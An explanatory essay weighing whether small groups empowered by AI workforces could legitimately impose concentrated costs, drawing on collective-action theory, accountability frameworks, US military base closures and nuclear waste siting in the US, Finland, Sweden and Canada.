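# Democratic legitimacy and AI-assisted decisions by small groups on collective problems

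## The question and the terms it needs

Democratic legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions that comes from being authorised and continually controlled by the people those decisions bind. Elected governments claim this right when they tax, build and regulate. Some problems strain the procedures behind it. Closing a surplus military base or choosing a site for nuclear waste, for example, can help nearly everyone in a country a little but hurt one town a great deal. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more pressing to decide how to handle such cases, because it may let a few people do work that once required the cooperation of thousands.

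Critics of existing procedures argue that legislatures and consensus procedures (decision rules under which every party, or nearly every party, must agree) stall on measures with concentrated costs, meaning losses that fall heavily on a few people while many others each gain a little. Some conclude that an empowered small group, meaning a few people who can decide and act on a collective problem without the agreement of those affected, should be free to go ahead. An AI workforce, many AI agents doing work that would otherwise need human staff, would make such a group practical. Opponents reply that the result is power concentration, in which a few people make the important decisions and others cannot check them. The two sides then debate who could question or stop the group, and whether such checks would bring back the delay that the group was meant to avoid.

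The case for bypassing stalled procedures depends on why they stall. If a better procedure could remove the cause, nobody needs to bypass them. Bypassing them also does damage if some of the stalled measures deserved to stall.

### Ten losers and 990 winners

Suppose a measure in a community of 1,000 people leaves 990 of them better off by 10 each and the other ten worse off by 500 each. The winners gain 9,900 in total and the losers lose 5,000, so the community gains 4,900 overall.

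Under a unanimity rule, the measure fails because each of the ten has a veto and a reason to use it. Under majority rule, it passes by 990 to 10, and the ten receive nothing for their loss. The example therefore supports only part of the complaint against democracy. Unanimity necessarily stalls when a measure imposes uncompensated losses on a few people. A simple majority vote does not stall, but it takes no account of how much each person loses.

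Legislatures respond to lobbying as well as to the number of people on each side. The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary article on the theory he published in 1965, explained why small groups lobby more than large ones. Everyone in a group gains from its success whether or not they helped, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. In the example, one loser could rationally spend up to 500 to defeat the measure alone. No winner would spend more than 10 to save it, even if that were enough, and since it almost never would be, the sensible contribution is nothing.

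Olson allowed two exceptions to his argument, small groups and groups with what he called selective incentives. These are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed, such as the closed shop, which makes union membership a condition of the job. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name leaves out his exceptions, which matter here because the ten losers are a small group, while the 990 winners are a large one and usually have no selective incentives.

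There is a remedy that needs no empowered group: the winners could pay. Dividing 5,000 among 990 people comes to about 5.05 each, which would leave every winner about 4.95 better off and every loser no worse off. At slightly more than 5.05, all 1,000 people would have a reason to vote yes. The economist Knut Wicksell made a general principle of this in 1896. As Olson recounts it, a state should normally undertake only spending that could win approximate unanimity under some division of the taxes. (Money does not always buy consent, as governments looking for nuclear waste sites have found.)

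If the loss rises to 1,500 each and nothing else changes, the ten lose 15,000 in total, the 990 still gain 9,900, and the community ends up 5,100 worse off. A majority vote still passes the measure by 990 to 10. A veto still blocks it, but blocking it is now better for the community as a whole. The 990 can't fully compensate the ten and still come out ahead, because that would take about 15.15 from each of them and each gains only 10. The measure breaks even when each of the ten loses 990.

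| | Loss of 500 each | Loss of 1,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain to the 990 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Total loss to the ten | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Net result | +4,900 | −5,100 |
| Majority vote | Passes, 990 to 10 | Passes, 990 to 10 |
| Unanimity without payment | Fails | Fails |
| Payment per winner that would cover the losses | About 5.05 | About 15.15 |

An outsider who sees only the votes cannot tell the two columns apart, because ten people object in both. A person who stands to lose 500 also has an incentive to claim 1,500. Anyone proposing to override the ten would have to know the true size of the loss, and bargaining over compensation is one of the few ways to find out. The sums also treat a unit of money as equally important to everybody. If a loss of 500 ruins someone while a gain of 10 goes unnoticed, +4,900 overstates the measure's value.

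### When the many win anyway

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this contrast between few and many to classify politics, according to whether a policy's costs fall on many people or a few and whether its benefits go to many or a few. The table takes the standard category names from *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, which applies Wilson's scheme to public health, and its examples from a Stanford course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

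| | Many bear the costs | A few bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Many benefit | Majoritarian politics: open debate among parties and voters (increases in welfare) | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaign on behalf of the public against an organised minority (closing loopholes) |
| A few benefit | Client politics: quiet deals at the general expense (works on rivers and harbours) | Interest-group politics: organised sides bargaining with each other (telecommunications) |

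The measure with ten losers belongs under entrepreneurial politics, named after political entrepreneurs, people who take opportunities to rouse the public. On Olson's logic alone, such campaigns would almost never succeed, but they do succeed. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, reports Wilson's observation that the United States passed automobile safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised business groups. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, makes the same point about environmental law. Members of environmental groups sent in small sums out of conviction. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, and environmental groups copied him by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with the worst records. Organised firms sometimes changed sides. American producers of CFCs,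 chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, endorsed the international agreement against CFCs once they saw windfall profits in it. Melnick concludes that Olson's model was "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete".

These successes were slow and depended on luck. According to Melnick, nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but they did not pass until 1990. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* describes entrepreneurial politics as occasional and short-lived, and says it usually follows a catastrophe or long and articulate leadership. It adds that special interests may recapture the agencies once the public loses interest. The claim that democracies cannot impose concentrated costs is therefore too strong. It is much easier to defend the claim that they do so late and irregularly, and for a problem with a deadline, lateness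 may be enough to make the critics' case.

A successful campaign also tends to leave out the 5.05. In Wilson's account, as Gustavsson relays it, campaigners in this kind of politics attack an "evil" and have little incentive to accommodate the people who will bear the cost, because compromise would weaken the bill's moral appeal. This is unjust to people who lose 500, and it is a plain mistake when the loss is 1,500. The campaign itself offers the losers no defence, though courts that protect minority rights offer some.

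Who counts as one of the ten is also open to argument. Gustavsson objects that Wilson never settled the baseline from which to measure costs. For example, if a Swedish proposal cuts a marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 per cent, people in that bracket still carry a burden for the benefit of the many compared with having no income tax, but receive a favour at everyone else's expense compared with the existing law. They can present themselves as a sacrificed minority while others see them as a privileged one. Anyone who defends overriding a minority has therefore chosen a baseline, often without stating it.

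### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

If unanimity is too slow and majority voting protects losers too little, a group needs another way to decide how many people must agree. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, treat this choice as a problem of minimising costs. They distinguish the external costs a person expects to suffer from other people's decisions from the decision-making costs of taking part, which are mainly the time and effort of reaching agreement. The person chooses a rule in advance, without knowing who will be on the winning side of any later question.

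*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* makes both costs depend on *Nₐ*, the number of people in a group of *N* who must agree before the group can act. External costs *C(Nₐ)* fall as *Nₐ* rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to a loss they can prevent. Decision-making costs *D(Nₐ)* rise with *Nₐ*, slowly at first and then steeply as it approaches *N*. The best rule requires *K* people to agree, where *K* is the value of *Nₐ* that minimizes *C + D*. The fraction of the group that must agree, *K/N*, therefore varies with the type of decision. The chapter argues that people will accept a lot of delay in return for something close to a veto over decisions that could severely damage their property or rights, while a less inclusive rule will do for ordinary public services.

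The steep rise near unanimity comes from hold-outs. As long as the group can do without any particular member, the others can bypass someone who asks too much. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, and each person can try to extract the whole gain from the agreement. In the 500 version of the example, suppose nine losers have accepted 500 each. The winners would still gain if they paid the tenth anything less than 5,400, and the tenth knows it. Everyone else with a veto knows it too, so strategic bargaining can make the talks collapse even though compensating every loser would leave 4,900 to share.

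Relaxing the rule slightly removes most of this trouble. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, cites towns where owners of a fifth of the property near a site can block an exception to the zoning plan, so four-fifths must consent, which is far easier to secure than unanimous consent. But in the community of 1,000, even a 99 per cent rule would let the measure pass against the votes of all ten losers. The zoning rule protects neighbours because it counts only them, so for a small minority facing a large loss, the choice of whom to count can matter more than the percentage.

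A person who does not yet know which of the 1,000 they will be can still calculate what the measure is worth to them on average. With a loss of 500, it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. With a loss of 1,500, it is worth −5.1. If future measures are a mixture of these two kinds, passing them all without compensation beats blocking them all only when more than 51 per cent are of the better kind. An advocate of acting without consent has to believe that the stalled measures meet this condition, though the calculation leaves out bargaining costs and any special fear of ruin.

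Dictatorship is the best rule if decision-making costs are all that matter. *The Costs of Decision-Making* grants this, and calls it the element of truth in the idea that dictatorships are more efficient. But people who think they might disagree with the dictator, and suffer for it, would refuse to hand over important decisions. The chapter adds that the cumbersome institutions of democracy would have little to recommend them if the common good were fairly easy to determine and everyone pursued it in place of their own interest. The case for empowering a small group needs a version of both assumptions, at least about the group itself.

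It also matters whether the proposal authorises one group or any group able to act. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which any resident may order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Everybody orders repairs for their own street, and the town spends far too much on roads. The average taxpayer would pay less if a single commissioner had exclusive power over repairs. On this reasoning, letting anyone act for everyone is worse for most people than giving that power to one person.

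AI could change this trade-off in opposite directions. If it made bargaining easier, the curve *D* would flatten, and the best rule would require more people to agree. If it instead allowed a few people to act alone, they would avoid the effort of reaching agreement but expose everyone else to the external costs.

### Legitimacy and accountability

The trade-off explains why people might accept a rule in advance, but not why the ten should obey it once they have lost. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, describes the function of legitimacy as securing voluntary compliance with unwelcome exercises of authority. Two kinds of reason can secure it. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in the decision, or "government by the people" in Abraham Lincoln's phrase. Output legitimacy is acceptance that a government earns by good results, Lincoln's "government for the people".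 If the ten must bear a loss of 500, both reasons apply, because they had the same vote as everyone else and the community gained. If the loss is 1,500, the results no longer justify it, and their vote is the only reason left. An empowered small group, by contrast, has no input legitimacy with the people it did not ask, so its legitimacy with them depends on its results and on whether others can judge those results.

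Judging results requires accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines this as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, and divides it into three stages:

- Information: the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, where things have gone wrong, explain and justify it.
- Debate: the forum can question the actor, both about the adequacy of the information and about the legitimacy of the conduct.
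- Consequences: the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

For Bovens, consequences need only be possible. The forum does not have to impose any, and another body can impose them instead. An ombudsman without formal powers of sanction, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because publishing documents obliges nobody in particular to read them or ask questions. Consultation is not enough either, because it happens before a decision and accountability, in Bovens's sense, comes afterwards. A company that publishes its plans and invites comments has therefore not yet made itself accountable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by the political scientist Olsen that includes building the capability to sanction misconduct as well as applying it. This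 matters when power is shifting, because a forum may keep its formal right to impose consequences after it has lost the means.

Some philosophers hold that democracy has value even where another arrangement would produce better results. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gathers several of their arguments. David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" is the mistake of inferring that someone has the right to command because they know more. Every scheme for rule by the knowledgeable relies on this inference. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Philip Pettit takes freedom to mean that nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere in other people's lives, so a kind ruler whom no one can contest still dominates them.

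Joseph Raz gives more weight to results. In his view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. But as Rost points out, people must still be able to assess the authority's record. Even an authority that asks for trust because of its results must therefore give outsiders a way to check them.

### Deciding with AI and letting AI decide

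Discussions of AI and democracy often fail to distinguish between two proposals. In the first, people make decisions with AI's help. For example, a legislature might use a model to estimate costs, negotiators might use one to look for a compromise, or a small group might use an AI workforce to carry out its plan. In the second, AI makes the decisions, and they take effect without any person having to adopt them.

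The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew this line in *State v. Loomis*, a case about criminal sentencing. It let judges consult COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, but required written warnings about the tool's limitations and forbade judges to treat its score as the determinative factor (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Although the decision stayed with the judge, Rost rates accountability in algorithmic sentencing as "strained", because trade secrecy blocks information about the method and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to justify errors before a dedicated forum. A human decision-maker can answer for the outcome but may be unable to explain the advice behind it.

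Letting AI decide raises a further difficulty. Democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and constitutional courts. Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability* that this works because the legislature or electorate can monitor these bodies, assess them and take the power back. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would understand them better than they understood it. Rost tests this hypothetical case against six requirements for legitimate authority and finds that it structurally fails four. He thinks better institutional design might fix two of these failures, but not those of public justification and non-domination. Because he is applying his own framework to a system that does not exist, his analysis is more useful for identifying the difficulty than for proving that it cannot be solved.

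The case for empowered small groups concerns people using AI to make decisions, even if the AI does nearly all the work. Someone still chooses the goal and gives the instructions, and that person may or may not be held accountable. An argument that AI has no right to rule therefore does not apply to such a group. Evidence that AI helps a thousand people reach agreement also does not support ten people who want to act without wider agreement.

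## How the United States closed military bases

Between 1988 and 2005, Congress allowed small commissions to settle, in five separate rounds, which towns would lose a military base. The procedure, Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), imposed concentrated costs without taking the final say away from elected officials. (Realignment means moving units and jobs from one base to another.)

### Why closures stopped

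For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases much as they saw fit. This changed in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. After large closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress required the Pentagon to complete long studies, report the results and wait before any major closure. Opponents could then argue in court that a study was inadequate or neglected the environment. The law effectively halted major closures, though it did not forbid them.

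Members of Congress had little reason to repeal it. A base supports jobs and shops in one district, while closing it saves each taxpayer a trivial sum, so by Olson's argument its defenders will work harder to keep it open than anyone else will to close it. Members with bases in their districts also had reason to help a threatened colleague, since they might need the favour returned. A majority could therefore agree that the country had too many bases and still protect each one when its closure was proposed.

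This history complicates the case for bypassing legislatures. The executive could once close bases quickly by deciding alone, but Congress withdrew that power after the executive had used it on a large scale. The Secretary of Defense and the armed services committees, who wanted closures to resume without favouritism or other political interference, negotiated the compromise of 1988.

### The procedure step by step

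The details changed between rounds. In its 2005 form the procedure ran as follows:

1. Congress authorises a round by law, and the authority later expires.
2. The Pentagon draws up a 20-year plan for the size of the forces, lists its sites and judges them by published criteria. Military value comes first, which covers readiness, the condition of land and facilities, room for extra forces in an emergency, and operating costs. Savings, the local economy, local infrastructure and the environment come second.
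3. The Secretary of Defense sends a list of proposed closures and realignments to an independent commission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checks the data.
4. The commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, visits bases and holds open hearings, typically over four months. It can change the list, but only where the Secretary has departed substantially from the criteria or the force plan, as GAO explains in *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022).
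5. The president accepts the whole list or returns it to the commission. If he does not send a list to Congress in time, the round ends.
6. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If it does not, the list becomes binding.
7. The Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

Putting every closure on one list ended the trading of favours. GAO counts 24 major bases closed in the 2005 round. Even if each were in a different district, their representatives would hold only 24 of the 435 House seats and would need 194 colleagues to reach a majority of 218. (Members facing smaller cuts would add somewhat to the 24.) Those colleagues could not offer to save one base in exchange for another, and many had a reason to let the list pass, because rejecting it might mean their own bases were considered for closure again.

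BRAC reversed the default so that delay no longer kept bases open. Before 1988, every base stayed open if Congress did nothing, but under BRAC the bases on the list closed unless majorities in both houses passed a joint resolution against it within 45 days. If the president stood by the list he had already accepted, he could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each house to override him. Members could also vote against a closure and tell voters they had fought it, knowing that it would go ahead anyway. That made closures easier to pass but left members somewhat less accountable.

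The published criteria and open hearings addressed the suspicion that presidents would punish their opponents' districts. A town could look at the figures and argue that the Pentagon had misapplied its own criteria. It also helped that Congress authorised each round before anyone had drawn up a list, so members, like the people in Buchanan and Tullock's account, did not yet know whether they would lose by it, although a member with an old, half-empty base could guess.

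Communities that lost bases also got some compensation. They could set up a redevelopment authority and write a plan for the land, which the Pentagon had to weigh heavily but did not have to follow. The Pentagon could hand over property below market value, or free, to communities that used it to create jobs. According to the *BRAC Fact Sheet* (2025) from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog that favours new closures, incomes in affected communities grew by an average of $4,220 in real terms in the ten years after the announcements, against $5,655 nationally. The group acknowledges that some communities suffered real hardship.

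In 2018 Congress also tried a version that depends on local consent, allowing the Pentagon to close a base without a commission if the state's governor recommended the closure and local governments supported it. The Congressional Research Service reports that by April 2019 no state had asked for a closure and the Pentagon did not intend to use the power. A few months is a short trial, but the result is what one would expect from the ten losers' veto in the earlier example.

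### What the five rounds cost and saved

The five rounds marked 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). On average, each round cut the Pentagon's infrastructure by about 5 per cent, measured by replacement cost. The table gives the Pentagon's figures as GAO reports them, in billions of dollars. The last column divides spending by yearly savings.

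| Round | First budget estimate | Spent by September 2020 | Claimed yearly savings | Years of savings needed to cover spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 1991 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1993 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1995 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| All rounds | 41.7 | 64.5 | 12.0 | 5.4 |

(The total for spending includes $0.4 billion that the Pentagon could not assign to a round.)

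Much of the extra spending went on cleaning up pollution. The first estimates left out most of this work because nobody knew how contaminated the land was until the Pentagon had investigated it. By September 2020 the Pentagon had spent $14.8 billion on cleaning and looking after closed bases and expected to need another $7 billion. Of the 8,820 sites that needed investigation, 1,486 were still unresolved, and 889 of those will need monitoring indefinitely.

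The savings are less certain than the spending. GAO considers the Pentagon's estimate of $12 billion a year for all five rounds outdated, and Pentagon officials told its auditors that recalculating it would not justify the effort. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, estimates $13.8 billion a year after adjusting for inflation, clean-up and other problems with the Pentagon's figure. GAO's earlier audit, *Military Base Closures*, reported that the first four rounds saved a net $28.9 billion through fiscal year 2003 and about $7 billion a year afterwards. The auditors called these savings substantial but the estimates imprecise. The early rounds very likely paid for themselves, but the exact net savings are uncertain. Shared among roughly 330 million residents, $12 billion a year comes to about $36 each.

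### The overrun of 2005

The commission expected the 2005 round to cost $21 billion. GAO reports in *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) that the figure had risen 67 per cent, to $35.1 billion, by the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2011. Construction accounted for most of the increase, and 14 of the round's 182 recommendations produced about 72 per cent of it. GAO expected 75 of the 182 to lose money over 20 years. The higher costs reduced the projected 20-year savings from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion, according to the construction magazine ENR.

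Some of the promised savings had looked doubtful from the start. In 2005, GAO's *Military Bases* attributed about 47 per cent of the projected yearly savings to military jobs that the Pentagon planned to move elsewhere. The people in those jobs would still be paid, so moving them might strengthen the forces but would free little money for other uses.

The purpose of the rounds had also changed. The first four took place as the Cold War ended and the armed forces shrank. In 2005 the country was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its forces were stable or growing. The 2005 commission found that many of the Pentagon's proposals aimed at "transformation", or reorganising the forces, and that some would never pay for themselves. The Congressional Research Service quotes a later assistant secretary of defense, Lucian Niemeyer, who said the department had deliberately used the round to renew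 its buildings. He added that the BRAC law, which stopped members of Congress from changing individual items on the list, had also limited their ability to oversee the costs.

### No sixth round

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in every budget request from fiscal year 2013 to fiscal year 2018, and Congress refused each time. The last request, in 2017, sought a round in 2021. *Inhofe* (Gould, 2017) reports that a leading Democrat supported it and a leading Republican opposed it. Congress also banned new rounds in its annual defence laws. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said in Seattle that Congress had stopped closures "for obvious reasons", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

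Local self-interest is probably only part of the explanation. Many observers also blame the cost of the 2005 round, and not all of the communities opposed another one. The magazine reports elsewhere that the Association of Defense Communities, which lobbies for places that depend on the military, urged Congress to "do a BRAC". The Pentagon was already cutting jobs base by base, which the association thought was worse than an open decision with a known end.

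The position had not visibly changed by October 2026. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorised $460 million for the base-closure account, $50 million more than the administration had requested (Tilghman 2026, *FY2026 NDAA*). With no round under way, that account mainly pays for clean-up and upkeep at bases already closed. A House subcommittee's draft for the following year, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has one section on base closures, which also only provides money.

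Congress was again trying to protect local services. *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*, in Navy Times, describes a proposal to block changes at 41 military clinics and hospitals and restore any services already cut. The Pentagon asked for power to sell military property largely on its own terms, with 14 days' notice to the defence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*. That request does not include the independent commission or the vote on a list. The Pentagon is also planning a new base, and states could compete to host it, Federal News Network reported on 1 October 2026 in *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’*. It would be the first newly built domestic installation since the 1980s.

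### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 applied a similar idea to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. It created an Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 members, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a set target, the board had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed other measures that saved as much. Waiving the savings altogether required a three-fifths vote in the Senate. The law forbade the board to ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so it could propose little except lower payments to doctors, drug plans and other providers. Opponents warned that lower payments would amount to rationing, because doctors might turn Medicare patients away.

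The board never acted. Spending growth stayed below the target, no president nominated any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018 with votes from both parties.

Both laws made the proposed cuts take effect unless Congress intervened. But each BRAC authority expired, so a Congress that disliked the results of the 2005 round could end the process by not authorizing another. The Medicare board was permanent, so its opponents had to repeal it, which gave them a law to campaign against for eight years.

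Doctors and drug companies also knew in advance that they stood to lose, because the statute made clear that any savings would come largely from payments to them, whereas most towns could hope that the commission would spare them until a closure list came out. They also had members, employees or customers in every congressional district. Bundling works by isolating a few losers from a majority with nothing at stake, so it is much less effective against an organised group that is present everywhere.

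Political support differed too. Both sides in the 1988 negotiations wanted some closures. The Affordable Care Act passed without any Republican votes, and even some Democrats disliked the board because it took Medicare payment decisions away from Congress. The base commissions could soon show savings, while the Medicare board had no record that could earn it output legitimacy. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The low growth in spending may have mattered as much as any of them, since it let Congress abolish the board without giving up any savings that year.

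### Whether the goal must come first

The base closures are good evidence that a small body can impose concentrated costs with democratic authority. The nine members of the 2005 commission could overrule the wishes of any town on the list. But the towns' representatives had voted for the procedure, and the law fixed the commission's task, its criteria and the date on which its power ended. The reasoning was public, so the towns that lost bases could check it. After 2005 Congress could also impose a consequence, in Bovens's sense, by refusing another round. An empowered small group that picks its own task has neither this authorization nor these checks. The same is true of an effort that cuts first and seeks approval later, as critics say the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) did in 2025.

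The record on speed is mixed. The commission usually deliberated for about four months, but the 2005 round took about ten years from authorisation to the end of the closures. Delegation shortened the political fight but did not eliminate the years of planning beforehand or of moving people and equipment afterwards.

A more serious objection is that the method works only when people already agree on the goal. A commission that ranks bases by military value can decide which ones the country needs least, but not whether the armed forces should shrink. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Rob Wittman, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military readiness, made this point when opposing a new round of closures. He wanted Congress to settle the size of the forces and review overseas bases before closing more at home.

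It is now doubtful that a surplus even exists. The Pentagon put its excess infrastructure at 22 per cent in 2016 and 19 per cent in 2017, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to give Congress a reasonable estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the active Army reported at a Pentagon briefing in January 2025 that it had about two million square feet of surplus space and a shortage of about the same size, because the spare space was in the wrong places. Congress's refusal to approve a sixth round of closures may therefore be partly a reasonable response to weak evidence, though an observer who saw only the refusal could easily mistake it for deadlock.

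The objection is largely right, but the agreement it requires is narrower than it sounds. In 1988 Congress had to agree only that some bases should close and that military value should determine which ones. Many collective problems may allow a similar agreement, even when the losers would never consent to their own losses. If people disagree about the goal, a small group would have to choose the goal as well as the losers, and the base-closure laws never gave a commission that power.

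## Choosing sites for nuclear waste by imposition and by consent

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for roughly 100,000 years. The countries furthest along in dealing with it plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels several hundred metres down. As with the American bases, people broadly agree on the goal but disagree about which district should bear the burden.

The United States imposed a site on Nevada, while Finland, Sweden and Canada let the proposed host communities refuse. By late October 2026, Finland had licensed its repository, Sweden was building one, and Canada was assessing a site that two communities had agreed to consider. The United States still had no repository for the spent fuel from its power stations.

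### Yucca Mountain

A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several sites. But in 1987 Congress directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Congress also offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. The initial payment came to about $8 a year per resident, and Nevada never accepted the offer.

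The right to object was weak in any case. A governor could veto the site, but simple majorities in both houses of Congress could override the veto. Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the site in April 2002, and by July the House had voted to override him by 306 to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39.

As with the base-closure lists, these votes were easy to win because most members' own districts were safe. Texas and Washington both had sites on the shortlist in 1987, so their representatives had a particular reason to prefer Nevada. But the Pentagon can close a base within six years, whereas a repository needs licences and yearly funding for decades, so a state that loses the vote can wait for better allies. Nevada's senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. According to *O’Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a “complicated question”*, an article from the partisan site American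 Journal News, the Obama administration terminated the project in 2010, and attempts to revive it between 2017 and 2019 failed. The government had by then spent nearly $15 billion. GAO found that the department cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to end the programme, according to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*.

Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the repository site, but the licensing proceeding is suspended and the site has no opening date, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*. More than 100,000 tons of spent fuel sit at 79 sites in over 30 states. The Energy Department has meanwhile sought volunteer states, and in July 2026 it announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which may host "campuses" that would make, recycle or dispose of nuclear fuel. It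 had received 28 applications from 26 states, according to Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. The department expects Congress will have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted repository, according to Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. Nevada's senators have proposed repealing that clause. Their separate bill to require the consent of host states and communities stalled in committee.

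Elected majorities twice overrode a minority without much trouble, but still got no repository. Someone who favours empowered small groups could answer that the override was too weak, and that a body with guaranteed money and no annual budget votes would have finished the repository. That may be true, but such a body would also have had to stay beyond voters' reach for several decades, which is what critics of power concentration fear.

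### Consent in stages

The three consent procedures differ in detail, but put together they run roughly as follows:

1. National law sets the goal and makes the producers of the waste pay, usually through a charge on nuclear electricity.
2. Communities volunteer, or the developer asks whether it may study their land.
3. The developer investigates in rounds, from maps to boreholes. A community can withdraw during this period.
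4. The community hires its own advisers, often with money from the developer or a national waste fund, and a safety regulator reviews the plans separately.
5. The community and the developer negotiate local benefits.
6. The community takes a final vote, in its council, by referendum or both.
7. National authorities decide whether to license construction and, later, operation.

Each stage commits the community to very little. Residents can find out how large their loss might be before they accept it, and the developer learns early which places will never agree.

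Finland came closest to choosing a site without calling for volunteers. A power company began investigating sites in the 1980s, and Posiva, the waste company that the country's nuclear operators set up, narrowed the search to four sites. In 1999 it picked Olkiluoto, next to a nuclear power station in the municipality of Eurajoki. The government could not approve the site without the municipality's agreement, which the council gave in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. Posiva had agreed to lease an old manor house from Eurajoki and lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. Eurajoki also collects property tax on the site. Parliament ratified the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3, on condition that Posiva confirm the quality of the rock at the depth where the waste would be buried, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

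The Finnish government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for such a facility. The licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*. Deutschlandfunk's *Betriebsgenehmigung für unterirdisches Endlager für Atommüll* (2026) reports that the safety regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the plant and that Posiva has no starting date yet.

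Sweden's early search for a site met angry protests. SKB, the Swedish operators' waste company, described those years to CoRWM (2026), the committee that advises the British government on radioactive waste. By the late 1980s SKB knew that suitable rock was everywhere, but it learned from the protests that "you can't just turn up with a digger". In 1992 it invited municipalities to volunteer. Storuman and Malå, in the far north, allowed preliminary studies but then voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. The final choice was between Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both already had nuclear power stations, and in 2009 SKB chose Forsmark in Östhammar.

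That year the operators promised the two municipalities up to 2 billion kronor in local investment, with three-quarters going to the one that did *not* get the repository. Both sides evidently saw the repository, with its jobs, as worth something in itself. Östhammar's council gave its final consent in 2020 by 38 votes to 7. The government approved the project in early 2022, construction began in 2025, and SKB plans to place the last canister in 2090, according to taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien*. (Swedish law lets the government override a municipality in exceptional cases, but it did not need to.)

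Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) began its search for a site in 2010, and 22 communities came forward. The last two municipalities under consideration were Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario, and South Bruce. In Ignace, 77 per cent of those who took part in a poll were in favour of hosting the site, and the council agreed in July 2024. In South Bruce, 51 per cent of voters were in favour that October. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to go on to the next stage, though the nation said this did not mean it approved the project. NWMO chose the Ignace area later that month.

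Ignace is to receive about C$170 million over several decades. It will also get a C$50 million "Centre of Expertise", whose final design NWMO unveiled in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). The federal assessment began only this year. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026) describes a repository that would hold 5.9 million bundles of fuel and operate for about 160 years.

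| | United States | Finland | Sweden | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local decision | Governor's veto, which Congress overrode in 2002 | Council, 20 to 7 | Council, 38 to 7 | 77% in Ignace's poll; Wabigoon Lake agreed to further study |
| Main local benefit | $10–20 million a year on offer, never accepted | Lease, loan and property tax | Up to 2 billion kronor, shared with the runner-up | About C$170 million for Ignace |
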